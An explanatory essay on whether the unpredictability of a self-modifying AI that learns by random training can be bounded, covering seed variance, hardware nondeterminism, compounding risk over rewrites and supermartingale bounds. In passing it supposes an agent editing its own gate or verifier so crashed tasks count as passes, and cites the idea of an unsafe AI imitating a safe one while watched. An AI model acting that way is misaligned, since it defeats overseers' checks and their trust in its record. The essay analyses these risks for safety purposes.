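# Can the unpredictability of a self-modifying AI be bounded when it learns by a stochastic process?

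## What would have to be predicted, and where chance enters

A self-modifying AI is a computer system that can change parts of itself: its weights (the numbers a neural network learns), its code, its tools, the procedure that trains it, or the rule for deciding which changes to keep. According to Hall's *Self-improving AI* (2007), self-improvement was one of seven topics in the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched the field. Attempts to build it failed for the next fifty years. Some systems built around large language models now make lasting changes to their own models, prompts, memories, tools and workflows. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys them.

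These systems also learn by a stochastic process, so what they learn depends on random draws. Nobody can predict exactly what such a system will be after ten changes, let alone a thousand, so the question is what people can still predict about it, and how confidently.

In an invented example, a small agent writes code for a company. Every night it draws 10,000 records at random from its log of finished tasks and fine-tunes its weights on them, which means training them a little further. It may also edit the fine-tuning script, which sets the filter that picks the records, the step size, and the number of passes over the records. Each night's training produces a candidate. A gate decides whether the candidate replaces the incumbent, the version now in use. Here the candidate must pass at least as many of 500 held-out tasks as the incumbent did. A program called the verifier runs those tasks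 and counts how many the candidate passes. A candidate that gets through the gate becomes the incumbent's successor and runs the next night's script.

### Four things one might predict

One might want to predict the agent's next action, such as which line of the script it will edit tomorrow night. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) puts the number of possible 20-token continuations at about 9.5 × 10⁹³ for a vocabulary of 50,000. Nearly all of these have negligible probability, so the count overstates the difficulty of prediction. Prediction is hard mainly because one different token can lead to a different tool call, which changes everything after it. Usually the only way to find out which edit the agent will make is to run it.

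Predicting the outcome is a separate problem. Whether the agent will solve more of the company's tasks a year from now than it does today depends on tasks nobody has seen yet.

An invariant is a property that every version of the agent is meant to have, whatever else changes. For example, an invariant could be that no version writes outside its own directory. To establish an invariant, an engineer needs to know that no edit available to the agent would break it, but does not need to know which edits the agent will make.

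One could also predict the probability of a specified event. For example, at some point in the next 100 nights, the gate might let through a candidate whose true pass rate is more than two percentage points below the incumbent's. The estimated probability can be small and well supported even if none of the individual edits could be predicted.

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) use Deep Blue to illustrate the difference between an outcome and an invariant. Deep Blue was the chess machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Nobody could have established by inspecting the machine that it would win, but an inspection might well have shown that it searched the tree of possible moves for winning positions rather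 than losing ones. They conclude that guarantees about what an agent is trying to do, given its knowledge, may be possible where guarantees about results are not.

Deep Blue makes inspection look easier than it is for a learned system. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) list its separate parts, including a single-chip chess search engine, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games. Someone can find out what the program is designed to achieve by checking which positions the evaluation function scores highly. The coding agent's weights have no part labelled as an evaluation function. They also change overnight, so an inspection is out of date the next day. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, makes this point about safety proofs, which hold for one particular piece of source code and have to be redone after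 each rewrite. He suspects that re-proving slightly altered code is easier than starting afresh. Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped to extend guarantees to the rewriting itself, on the ground that computer chips are almost perfectly deterministic, but that argument has its own difficulties.

### Why not write the whole thing by hand?

A programmer who writes every rule by hand knows what the rules are, even if she can't foresee everything that follows from them. Developers who use learning give up this knowledge, partly to save labour. In 1950 Alan Turing estimated that he produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might complete an intelligent program if they threw nothing away. He proposed instead to program something like a child's mind and teach it. Hall estimates that the teaching takes less than 1% of the work of direct programming.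 The field still relied on direct programming for about half a century, and Hall judged in 2007 that it had nearly produced the equivalent of a mind with everything except the ability to learn and grow.

The second reason, which more labour does not remove, is that people often cannot state the rules they want a machine to follow. Yudkowsky and colleagues argue this for human values, which they say are extremely complicated and can't be seen at a glance by introspection. They suggest that an AI might have to learn these values by watching people and asking questions. The same is true of simpler things, such as what makes a patch to a program good. The company in the example can collect 10,000 patches that its engineers liked, but it could not write the rule that separates them from the ones they didn't. So its engineers write a learning procedure, which uses some random draws to produce the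 behaviour.

### What the system can rewrite

How much anyone can promise about the agent depends a good deal on which of its parts are within its reach. In the example these are:

- the weights, which the nightly fine-tuning changes;
- the code around the model, including its prompts, stored memories and tools (the agent might add a standing instruction to run the tests before it submits a patch);
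- the training procedure, here the fine-tuning script;
- the gate (the agent might relax "no worse than the incumbent" to "no more than three points worse", or cut the 500 tasks to 50);
- the verifier (the agent might edit the counting program so that a task that crashes counts as a pass).

Pu and colleagues sort such changes by function. They write *h* for the policy that does the tasks, *B* for the choices that govern how the policy learns, and *U* for the procedure that revises those choices. One cycle of improvement is then

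hₜ₊₁ = A(Bₜ, hₜ, Eₜ₊₁)

(Bₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(Bₜ, hₜ₊₁, Fₜ₊₁)

where *A* is the learning process, *E* is new experience and *F* is feedback on how earlier attempts went. The agent's weights belong to *h*, its script to *B*, and its way of choosing edits to the script to *U*. On the second line *U* stands on both sides: the revising procedure produces its own replacement. That is the survey's test for *recursive* self-improvement, and an agent that only fine-tunes its weights under a fixed script does not meet it.

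The survey illustrates the scheme with three variants of a coding agent much like this one. One rewrites its own prompt so that it tests patches before submitting them. Another rewrites the rule that selects its training examples. The last rewrites the procedure that revises that rule, replacing a direct adjustment from failure counts with a search over several candidate rules. In all three, the acceptance criteria come from outside the agent and stay fixed, which is a strong condition. As long as the agent cannot edit the gate or the verifier, every candidate faces the same test, and a guarantee about the test carries over from night to night. Once the agent can edit them, guarantees about the old gate no longer cover what the new one lets through. Yampolskiy left open whether a self-improving program must keep some segments unchanged, particularly its encoded goals and verification module.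 He compared these segments to stretches of DNA that many related species share.

### Where chance enters

Much of the randomness comes from training. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) lists random initial weights, the shuffling of the data, random alterations of the training examples (such as flipping a picture), random operations inside the network, and the low-level software that does the arithmetic. In one test, the last of these changed the output of a single operation by only 0.003%, but training amplifies small differences. Changing one weight by the smallest amount the machine can represent led to a substantially different final model.

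The agent's own outputs are another source of chance. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a decoder usually draws one at random. Hydari and Iqbal describe this step in two ways. Until the random numbers are fixed, the output *Y* is a sample from a distribution, Y ~ D(P(· | S)), where *S* is the agent's state, *P* the model's probabilities and *D* the decoder. Once they are fixed, the output is an ordinary function of its inputs, Y = D(P(· | S), R), where *R* is the state of the pseudo-random number generator. The generator is a deterministic program, and a single number, the seed, determines all its draws. Choosing the seed therefore removes much of the apparent chance in machine learning.

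A seed does not control the environment. As Hydari and Iqbal point out, it cannot keep a web page or a database row from changing, or prevent a timeout. The coding agent learns from a log of tasks that people gave it, and no setting in its script determines what they will ask for next week.

Chance also enters through the hardware's arithmetic. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes the effect on a large open language model. The model received the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different texts, even though the decoder always took the most probable token and so did no sampling. All 1,000 outputs were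 identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The cause is in dispute. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute such differences to rounding combined with the order in which parallel threads run. Thinking Machines Lab objects that the same multiplication, repeated on the same graphics processor, gives identical bits every time, even with parallel threads. It attributes the differences to batch size, the number of requests a server handles together, which changes how the processor splits up its sums, so traffic from other users alters the answer. When the lab made the sums independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical, which is strong evidence for its explanation. The measurements of Yuan and colleagues also fit this explanation, because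 they varied the type of processor, the number of processors and the batch size, each of which can reorder a sum without any race between threads. Across twelve such set-ups, the accuracy of one small reasoning model on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in a 16-bit number format and zero in a 32-bit one.

Engineers can remove this kind of chance, but the computation runs slower. At Thinking Machines Lab, a job that took 26 seconds took 42 with the improved version of the lab's fix. Another team later cut the overhead to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), which concludes that exact reproducibility is an engineering problem and not a fundamental limit. For training, *DASH* (2026) reports that a widely used deterministic routine reduces speed by up to 37.9%, and that industry is increasingly adopting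 deterministic training anyway. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) go furthest in *OPEN-1B*, where they trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters so that an outsider can replay any single step on ordinary hardware and get the same bits. Fixing the seed was not enough, because a processor and two makes of graphics chip turn the same seed into three different sequences. The researchers had to write their own random number generator, force every sum into one order, and make the order of the data independent of the number of machines.

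With a fixed seed and a saved copy of the data, an auditor can rerun night 40 and obtain the same weights. But predicting those weights from the seed on night 1 would require running all forty nights, which is impossible if the log for night 40 does not exist yet. The seed also gives "probability" a definite meaning. The probability of an event is the share of possible draws, of seeds and of data, on which the event happens.

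### What a guarantee rests on, and what "bounded" means

A guarantee about the agent can rest on a proof, a statistical test or a record of good behaviour, which differ in strength and in how they fail.

A proof derives the property from axioms that describe the program, the machine it runs on and perhaps its surroundings. It covers every case that satisfies the axioms, including untested ones. The best-known design of this kind is the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving the rewrite useful. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe its improvements as provably optimal "given certain assumptions". If the real machine departs from the axioms, the proof is still valid but its guarantee no longer applies to that machine.

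A statistical test runs the candidate on randomly drawn cases and counts the failures. Suppose the verifier runs a candidate on 500 independent tasks and it never deletes a file it should have kept. If its true rate of doing so were *p*, the chance of a clean result would be (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.6%. The verifier can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than about 0.6%. Halving that figure takes about twice as many tasks. The reasoning fails if next month's tasks differ from the ones in the test, which statisticians call distribution shift, or if the agent has already trained on the same 500. A proof or test result that someone else can check serves as a certificate.

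After the agent has run for a year without an incident, the company has a record of good behaviour. But nobody drew the cases at random or fixed in advance what would count as a failure, and much of the record belongs to versions no longer in use. The record also counts as evidence only to the extent that a bad system would probably have caused an incident. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe how an unsafe AI might imitate a safe one for as long as exposure would prevent it from achieving its goals, in which case one would expect a year without incidents from either.

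A claim that the agent's unpredictability is *bounded* must specify an event, a maximum probability, a time horizon and a set of assumptions. It says that if the assumptions *A* hold, the probability that the event *E* happens by time *T* is at most ε. For the coding agent, the claim might be that the probability of the gate ever letting through a candidate more than two points worse than the incumbent over the next 100 nights is at most 5%. The assumptions would be that the test tasks are independent draws from the tasks the agent will face, and that the agent cannot edit the gate or the verifier.

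Without a stated horizon, the 5% could refer to one night or to all hundred. The choice of event matters as much, because this bound does not cover an agent that passes more tasks and also starts to delete files. The assumptions *A* may also be false, so the overall probability of the event can be as high as ε plus the probability that *A* fails. For a proven invariant, ε = 0, but the second term remains. If the company's engineers think there is a one in ten chance that the agent can find a way to edit its own gate, they cannot use this bound to put the overall risk below 15%, however carefully they ran the 500 tasks.

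## The same training recipe run many times

If the probability of an event is the share of random draws on which it happens, one can estimate it by running the same training recipe many times, changing only the seed, and counting the runs in which the event happens. Training costs money, so most published results come from one run or a few.

An early exception is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, in which McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned Google's language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 copies started from the same pre-trained weights and learned from the same examples, differing only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top. On the standard test, which resembles the training data, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples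 on average.

The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, which detects reliance on crude shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this one, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. Guessing would have scored 50%. The copies had nearly equal scores on the standard test, so nobody could have used those scores to pick out the better ones.

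McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, so small accidents determine which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) supports this, reporting that the 100 copies fall into two groups. One group uses syntax and does relatively well on the word-overlap examples, while the other treats a sentence more or less as a bag of words and fails badly. The groups are also in separate basins of the loss landscape (the loss is the error that training is meant to reduce).

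### Abilities that a run either learns or doesn't

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, looked for such splits with far more runs per setting than usual. In one experiment they trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes the runs formed two clusters, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly could not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size.

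This bears on a dispute about "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. A researcher who trains one model per size will see a sudden jump when a run lands in the successful cluster, even if the odds of success have barely changed. Sceptics have argued that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, in which an answer with one wrong digit scores the same as nonsense. Zhao and colleagues therefore rescored the sums with a continuous measure of error, and the two clusters remained.

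They found a similar split in a real language model with half a billion parameters. They re-randomised its last attention layer and its output layer 80 times, and trained each version further on news text mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mix, some versions scored near 0% on the exam because they never learned to answer in the required format. Others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Once the share passed 20%, all 80 versions scored around that level or above. The loss on the training text formed a single smooth hump across the 80 seeds, so an engineer watching only the loss would not have seen that the runs had split.

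The point in a run at which an ability appears is also partly random. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) follows ten runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. It links the sudden appearance of an ability to the moment when the model learns the attention patterns the task needs, meaning which earlier words to draw on when processing a new one.

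### Is familiar data the dividing line?

These results suggest that averages on familiar data generally vary little between runs, while behaviour on unfamiliar data varies a lot, though there are exceptions to both.

The best support for its first half comes from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which added 45 training runs to the five that already existed, giving ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds, but individual answers were less consistent, so two runs with similar scores can get rather different questions right. Agreement between runs, measured by Cohen's κ, settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 means agreement no more often than chance and 1 means complete agreement. On four-way questions where every option comes up equally often,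 a κ of 0.5 would mean that two runs give the same answer about 62% of the time.

Even in the averages, two of the fifty runs fell outside the normal range for their size, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss. Both were among the ten runs at the largest size, and one in five is a high rate for anyone about to pay for a single large run.

Fine-tuning can be unstable on familiar data too. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning a smaller and a larger BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. It separates real differences in performance between runs from differences that arise only because some runs happen to suit the particular test questions. The second kind disappears on a new test from the same source. For the smaller BERT, the error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points on the actual test, but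 an estimated 0.21 points over the whole population of such questions. For the larger one, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of its spread reflected real differences between runs.

The coding agent's gate could have the same problem if the company trained several candidates each night and kept the one that passed the most of its 500 tasks. With the smaller BERT, the seeds in the top 15% on one set of questions scored only 0.09 points above average on another set. If the agent's fine-tuning behaves like that, the chosen candidate's lead over the others would mostly be luck.

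The second half of the rule also has exceptions. In McCoy and colleagues' experiment, the copies scored fairly consistently on five of the six broad categories in HANS, though sometimes they were consistently bad. For example, every copy scored between 0% and 4% on the passive sentences that the word-overlap shortcut gets wrong. The exam questions on which Zhao and colleagues' runs differed were similar to some of the training data, so unfamiliarity can't explain the difference.

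How fully the training data determine a behaviour is a better guide to whether runs will agree on it. Zhao and colleagues tested this with models that learn to turn statements into questions. All the question examples in training fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. On sentences where the two rules give different answers, most of the six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. Three-layer models scored around 70% because they applied neither rule consistently. Making a model larger therefore does not always make its runs more alike. If the coding agent's log contains only tasks that a shortcut and a proper method both solve, candidates from two nights could pass the same 500 tasks and still differ sharply on the first task that the shortcut fails.

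### Refusals

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, and what the model learns also depends on the seed. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 one-billion-parameter models. They pre-trained three models on each of 25 datasets (pre-training is the long first stage, on general text), then gave each model the same safety training under two seeds. They measured how often each of the 150 final models refused each prompt in a shared set, taking 20 answers per prompt.

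When two models shared a pre-training run and differed only in the seed of the safety training, their refusal rates correlated at 0.984 across prompts, where 1 would be a perfect match. When they came from different pre-training runs on the same data, the correlation fell to 0.811. Repeating one pre-training run with the same seed gave a correlation of only 0.844, so the seed alone did not reproduce the original model's behaviour. Small differences in the processors' arithmetic were apparently enough to produce a different model.

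The depth of the change therefore matters for a self-modifying system. An agent that keeps its pre-trained weights and repeats a short round of safety training will probably refuse mostly the same requests as before. If it retrains itself from scratch, the company should repeat all its refusal tests, even if the data and the script are unchanged. It is unknown whether the numbers are similar in much larger models.

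Further fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, and here the direction of the change was easier to predict than its size. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares five fine-tunings per setting and reports that harmfulness rose substantially over the original model in every case. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model scored 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness depending on the seed.

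Some of the variation in such measurements comes from how a trained model picks its words. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measures how often a model flips between refusing and complying when someone repeats a prompt. The average flip rate was 19.4% at temperature 1.0, an ordinary amount of randomness in word choice, and 7.8% at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable word. A tester who asks each question once can't distinguish this noise from a difference between two training runs.

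### The effect of changing one weight

Summers and Dinneen found that the smallest possible change to one weight could lead to a substantially different model. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured how this sensitivity changes during training. They trained a small image classifier up to some point, copied it, and slightly altered the weights of one copy. Then they finished training both copies on the same data in the same order, with all other randomness fixed, so any difference between the final models came from the alteration.

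The finished copies were compared by their loss barrier, the largest rise in the loss on a straight line between the two sets of weights. A barrier of zero means that the copies ended in the same basin. Changing one weight at the very start of training was enough to produce a barrier. Matching up the neurons of the two copies did not remove it, which suggests that the copies had learned different functions rather than the same function with the neurons reordered.

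The sensitivity faded quickly. After 0.5% of training, equally small changes led to much lower barriers. Halfway through, only very large changes, about a tenth of the scale of the initial weights, had any such effect. The gap between the copies also did not grow exponentially, as small errors do in a textbook chaotic system.

Pre-trained networks were far more stable than freshly initialised ones, which helps if an agent only fine-tunes itself each night. But more pre-training did not always help. On some language tasks, the BERT checkpoint with the most pre-training had the largest barriers after fine-tuning, and Kwok and colleagues saw a similar trend when they fine-tuned a larger model on mathematics problems. A company would therefore have to measure how much the candidates vary between seeds, because it can't assume that a well-trained incumbent will yield nearly the same one each time.

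### Why a repeatable run is still hard to foresee

In the butterfly experiment, the researchers removed randomness from training, so repeating a copy's run would give the same result. They still had to finish training each copy to find out which basin it would reach.

The same is true of a model's answers. Among the 1,000 answers that Thinking Machines Lab collected before it fixed the order of the arithmetic, the most common text appeared 78 times. Someone who knew every text and its frequency could have guessed the next one correctly about 8% of the time. Once the order was fixed, one answer was enough to know all the others, but someone still has to run the model to get that answer, and run it again if the prompt changes by a word.

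An example from Yuan and colleagues shows why a rough calculation can't replace running the model. On one hardware set-up, a model gave the word "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so it produced "have" instead and the rest of the answer diverged. Deterministic arithmetic settles such near-ties the same way every time. To predict which way, a forecaster would need to calculate the probabilities to within a hundredth of a percentage point, and do the same for every later near-tie, which more or less means running the model.

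Repeatability does have practical value, because an engineer who changes one line of a training script and nothing else knows that the line caused any difference in the result. It can also prevent some failures. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its own answers. The software that generated the answers and the software that updated the weights computed slightly different probabilities, and without a correction the reward collapsed partway through training. When the lab made the probabilities match to the last bit, training went smoothly.

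### Ten runs and the eleventh

A random process can be very predictable on average. Nobody can predict one toss of a fair coin, but in 10,000 tosses the number of heads will be between 4,900 and 5,100 about 95% of the time. The same is true of the 100 copies of BERT. Their accuracy on sentences with swapped subjects and objects averaged 19%, with a standard deviation of 17 points. The standard error of that mean is 17/√100, or 1.7 points, so the mean of another 100 copies would very probably be within about five points of it. A single new copy could still score almost anywhere between 0% and 66%.

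For the coding agent, suppose the company trains tonight's candidate ten times. Each run starts from the same incumbent and uses the same script and the same 10,000 records, and only the seed changes. The ten candidates pass these percentages of the 500 tasks:

71.2, 70.4, 72.0, 70.8, 71.6, 71.0, 70.2, 71.8, 71.4, 70.6

The mean is 71.1 and the standard deviation, *s*, is 0.61. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the recipe's long-run average is

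71.1 ± 2.26 × *s*/√10 = 71.1 ± 0.4

and the 95% interval for the eleventh run is

71.1 ± 2.26 × *s* × √(1 + 1/10) = 71.1 ± 1.4

The factor 2.26 is larger than the usual 1.96 because ten runs give only a rough estimate of *s*. With more runs, the width of the interval for the average shrinks towards zero, but the interval for a single new run never gets much narrower than about ± 1.2 because runs of the same recipe vary by that much.

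The chance of a worse run can also be estimated without assuming a bell curve. If the eleven runs are independent draws from the same recipe, each is equally likely to be the worst, ignoring ties. The eleventh therefore has a 1 in 11 chance, about 9%, of scoring below the other ten, which here means below 70.2.

Now suppose the company gives the same ten candidates an unfamiliar test, and eight score 95% while two score 5%. The mean is 77% and the standard deviation is 38 points. The bell-curve formula now puts the eleventh run between −13% and 167%, which is useless. The mean is also a poor forecast, because no run scored near 77%. Counting failures makes more sense. Two of the ten runs failed, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 56% for the true failure rate. Even if none had failed, ten runs would have been far too few to rule out a rare failure.

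All these figures apply to a recipe tested on a fixed set of tasks. Using a new set of 500 tasks from the same source would typically change a candidate's score by about two points, more than changing the seed does in this example. The figures describe what the recipe tends to produce, so the company still has to test the particular candidate it plans to install.

The eleventh run must also come from the same recipe, but tomorrow night's training will not, because it will start from a new incumbent and a longer log, and the agent may have edited the script. The company can measure the spread again by training tomorrow's candidate ten times, which may be practical for a short fine-tune. Repeating pre-training takes far more compute. Chang and colleagues cite a set of ten pre-training runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, each of which took about 15,000 GPU-hours on A100 chips. If an agent could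 edit its own pre-training script, a single edit would make those measurements out of date.

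## Whether small risks add up over a billion rewrites

Even if the company measures the risk of tonight's rewrite and finds it tiny, the agent will run a similar risk when it rewrites itself again tomorrow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2010 paper that used Deep Blue as an example, argued in a 2012 online comment that such risks add up to near certainty. He was describing an AI that modifies itself a billion times, with some independent chance of warping its goals each time.

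If each rewrite fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* rewrites all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which is close to 1 − e^(−np) when *p* is small.

| Chance of failure per rewrite | Over 3,650 rewrites (ten years of nights) | Over a billion rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 31% | practically 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.4% | practically 100% |
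| 1 in a billion | 0.0004% | 63% |
| 1 in a trillion | less than 0.000001% | 0.1% |

Yudkowsky wrote that any such probability would add up to about 1. The last row shows that this claim is too strong, but keeping the total risk over a billion rewrites below 5% requires a risk per rewrite of about 1 in 20 billion.

At one rewrite a night, a billion rewrites would take 2.7 million years. Yudkowsky was thinking of a much faster system. His essay *What I Think, If Not Why* puts a week at about 10¹⁵ serial operations for processors running at 2 gigahertz. A billion rewrites in a week would leave a million operations for each, or about half a millisecond. That might be enough for a small code edit, but not for a night of fine-tuning. An agent that changes mostly by training will make far fewer rewrites, though the first row of the table shows that a few thousand can be enough for small risks to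 add up.

The formula looks as if it needs every rewrite to be independent of the others, but the argument needs less than that. Write *pₜ* for the chance that rewrite *t* fails, given that all the earlier ones succeeded. The chance that *n* rewrites all succeed is then

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If every *pₜ* is at least *p*, the total risk is at least 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Yudkowsky called this kind of failure chance "conditionally independent", meaning that each step carries some new risk even if all earlier steps went well. The total risk is never more than the sum p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ. To avoid the conclusion that small risks add up, one has to show that this sum stays small or that a failure need not be permanent.

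### Proofs on a nearly deterministic chip

Yudkowsky proposed using mathematical proof to keep these risks from adding up. His 2013 post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* introduced a draft paper and motivated formal work on how an agent can trust its successors. It argues that a proof is as strong as its axioms. A billion proofs from true axioms add no significant risk at each step, and if the axioms are false, the proofs may all fail for that same reason. If there is a 1% chance that the axioms are false, the total risk from this source is at most 1%, whether the system rewrites itself ten times or a billion times. Yudkowsky did not claim that this would make an AI perfectly safe.

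The axioms have to describe the place where the rewriting happens, and he thought a computer chip was unusually easy to describe because it is almost perfectly deterministic. Chips do make occasional errors, and one participant in the discussion pointed out that this applies even to a theorem prover on ordinary hardware. In a separate exchange, Yudkowsky mentioned one way to reach extremely low failure probabilities, which is to start from transistors that rarely fail and prove that the code as a whole still works if any single instruction goes wrong. For example, suppose the hardware makes an error in one rewrite out of 100 million. Over a billion rewrites, about ten would contain an error. If the code tolerates one error per rewrite, a rewrite fails only if it has at least two. If errors are independent, the probability of that is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ per rewrite, or 1 in 20 million over the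 billion.

This argument works well for a program that edits its own code by explicit rules, but it is much weaker for a system that learns. A proof that the chip executes the fine-tuning script correctly does not show that the resulting weights will behave well, and the weights also depend on which records the script draws from the log. Fixing the seed does not help, because whoever chooses it doesn't know in advance whether it will produce weights that behave well. Yudkowsky acknowledges part of the difficulty in his post. He describes first-order logic, the formal language of the draft paper, as a poor fit for most environments outside a chip, and limits the determinism argument to the early stages of self-modification.

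### Could a later version repair the damage?

The compounding formula treats a single failure as final. One critic replied to Yudkowsky that nobody can assume a bug will survive a billion rewrites undetected. The fourth or tenth version of the system might fix its designers' mistakes, perhaps with human help.

Others answered that this depends on where the bug is. A bug in how the system chooses changes may lead it to mislabel its bugs and even add more. In the coding agent, a bug that makes the fine-tuning script use each record twice might lower the pass rate, and the gate would then reject the candidate. A bug that makes the verifier count crashed tasks as passes would raise the pass rate, so the gate would favour the candidates that crash most.

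Whether small risks add up also depends on what has gone wrong. An agent that has become worse at its tasks has a reason to repair itself, since almost any goal is easier to achieve with better abilities, but an agent whose goals have changed has no such reason. One participant said that learning what its designers intended would no more change what an agent wants than learning the mass of the Moon would.

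Even so, repair can reduce the risk a lot. Suppose later versions fix 99% of failures before they do lasting harm. With a failure rate of 1 in a billion per rewrite, the risk of an unrepaired failure over a billion rewrites drops from 63% to 1%. With a rate of 1 in a million, the risk is still above 99.99%. Repair has the same effect as a smaller *p*, so the risk still compounds, but more slowly. A 99% repair rate is more plausible if the company prevents the agent from modifying the verifier, because a fault in the agent then can't corrupt the program that looks for faults.

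### Failures with a common cause

Another participant objected to the assumption that each rewrite brings a new risk. Either the design contains a flaw that sometimes spoils rewrites, or it doesn't. Suppose the chance that the flaw exists is π, and that if it exists it spoils each rewrite with probability *q*. The total risk is

π × [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ]

which can never exceed π. With π = 1% and q = 1 in a million, the risk over a billion rewrites is 1%. Someone who looked only at the first rewrite would find a failure probability of π × q, or 1 in 100 million. Putting that number into the compounding formula gives a total risk of over 99.99%, which is wrong because the failures all depend on the same flaw.

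A record of clean rewrites is also evidence that the flaw is absent. If the flaw would spoil one rewrite in ten, ten clean rewrites reduce the probability that it exists from 1% to about 0.35%. If it would spoil only one in a million, ten clean rewrites give the company almost no evidence, and a similar reduction would take about a million. The participant who raised the objection also noted this limit, and added that a designer might deliberately accept a drift probability of 10⁻¹⁰ per rewrite to save computing time, which adds up to about 10% over a billion rewrites.

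Yudkowsky's proposal for proofs relies on the same idea, since all the proofs share one set of axioms. The disagreement is therefore about which failures have a common cause. In a system that learns by a stochastic process, some failures probably don't have one. The 100 copies of BERT differed only in their random draws, yet some learned a crude shortcut while others largely avoided it. A coding agent that makes new random draws every night takes that kind of risk each time. If it also edits its script, each edit could introduce a new flaw.

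### Risks that shrink

If the risk per rewrite falls quickly enough, the total risk stays small however many rewrites follow. One participant's example was failure probabilities of 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, which add up to about 1.1%.

The total chance of failure depends on how fast the risk per rewrite falls. Suppose the risk at rewrite *t* is 0.01/*t*, so that the hundredth rewrite carries a hundredth of the risk of the first. Over a billion rewrites these risks still add up to 0.21, and the total chance of failure is about 19%. If the risk is 0.01/*t*² instead, the sum never exceeds 0.017, however many rewrites there are.

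Something has to cause the decline. A growing system might use more of its computing power to check each change, but a participant pointed out that something would have to produce that strategy. Another critic doubted that outside help could arrive quickly enough, or that anyone could know the probabilities well enough to add them up. A gate can also impose a decline by allocating a fixed error budget on a schedule that makes each acceptance test stricter than the last. Obtaining enough evidence to pass such tests is harder.

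### A risk score that does not rise on average

Jacob Steinhardt proposed using a supermartingale to bound the total risk even if every step involves real chance. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is never above its present value.

Suppose the company can give each version of the agent a risk score *Rₜ* that is never negative. The score starts at 0.01, and any failure pushes it to 1 or higher. The score may go up or down after a rewrite, but its expected value never rises:

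E[Rₜ₊₁ | everything up to t] ≤ Rₜ

Now stop watching at the first failure, or at rewrite *T* if there has been none. Call the score at that moment *R\**. Since the expected score never rises from one step to the next, and stopping simply freezes it, the expected value of *R\** is at most 0.01. But *R\** is at least 1 whenever there has been a failure and at least 0 otherwise, so its expected value is also at least the probability of failure. Putting the two together,

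P(failure by T) ≤ E[R\*] ≤ 0.01

This argument holds however large *T* is, so the chance of ever failing is at most 1%. It is a special case of Ville's inequality, by which the chance that a non-negative supermartingale ever reaches a level *c* is at most its starting value divided by *c*.

For example, suppose each rewrite doubles the score with probability 1/3 and halves it with probability 2/3. The expected score stays the same, because 2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 1. Starting from 0.01, the score needs seven more doublings than halvings to reach 1. The chance of ever reaching 1 is (1/2)⁷, or about 0.8%. The compounding argument does not apply here because in most histories the score falls far below 0.01, where failure would require many more doublings than halvings.

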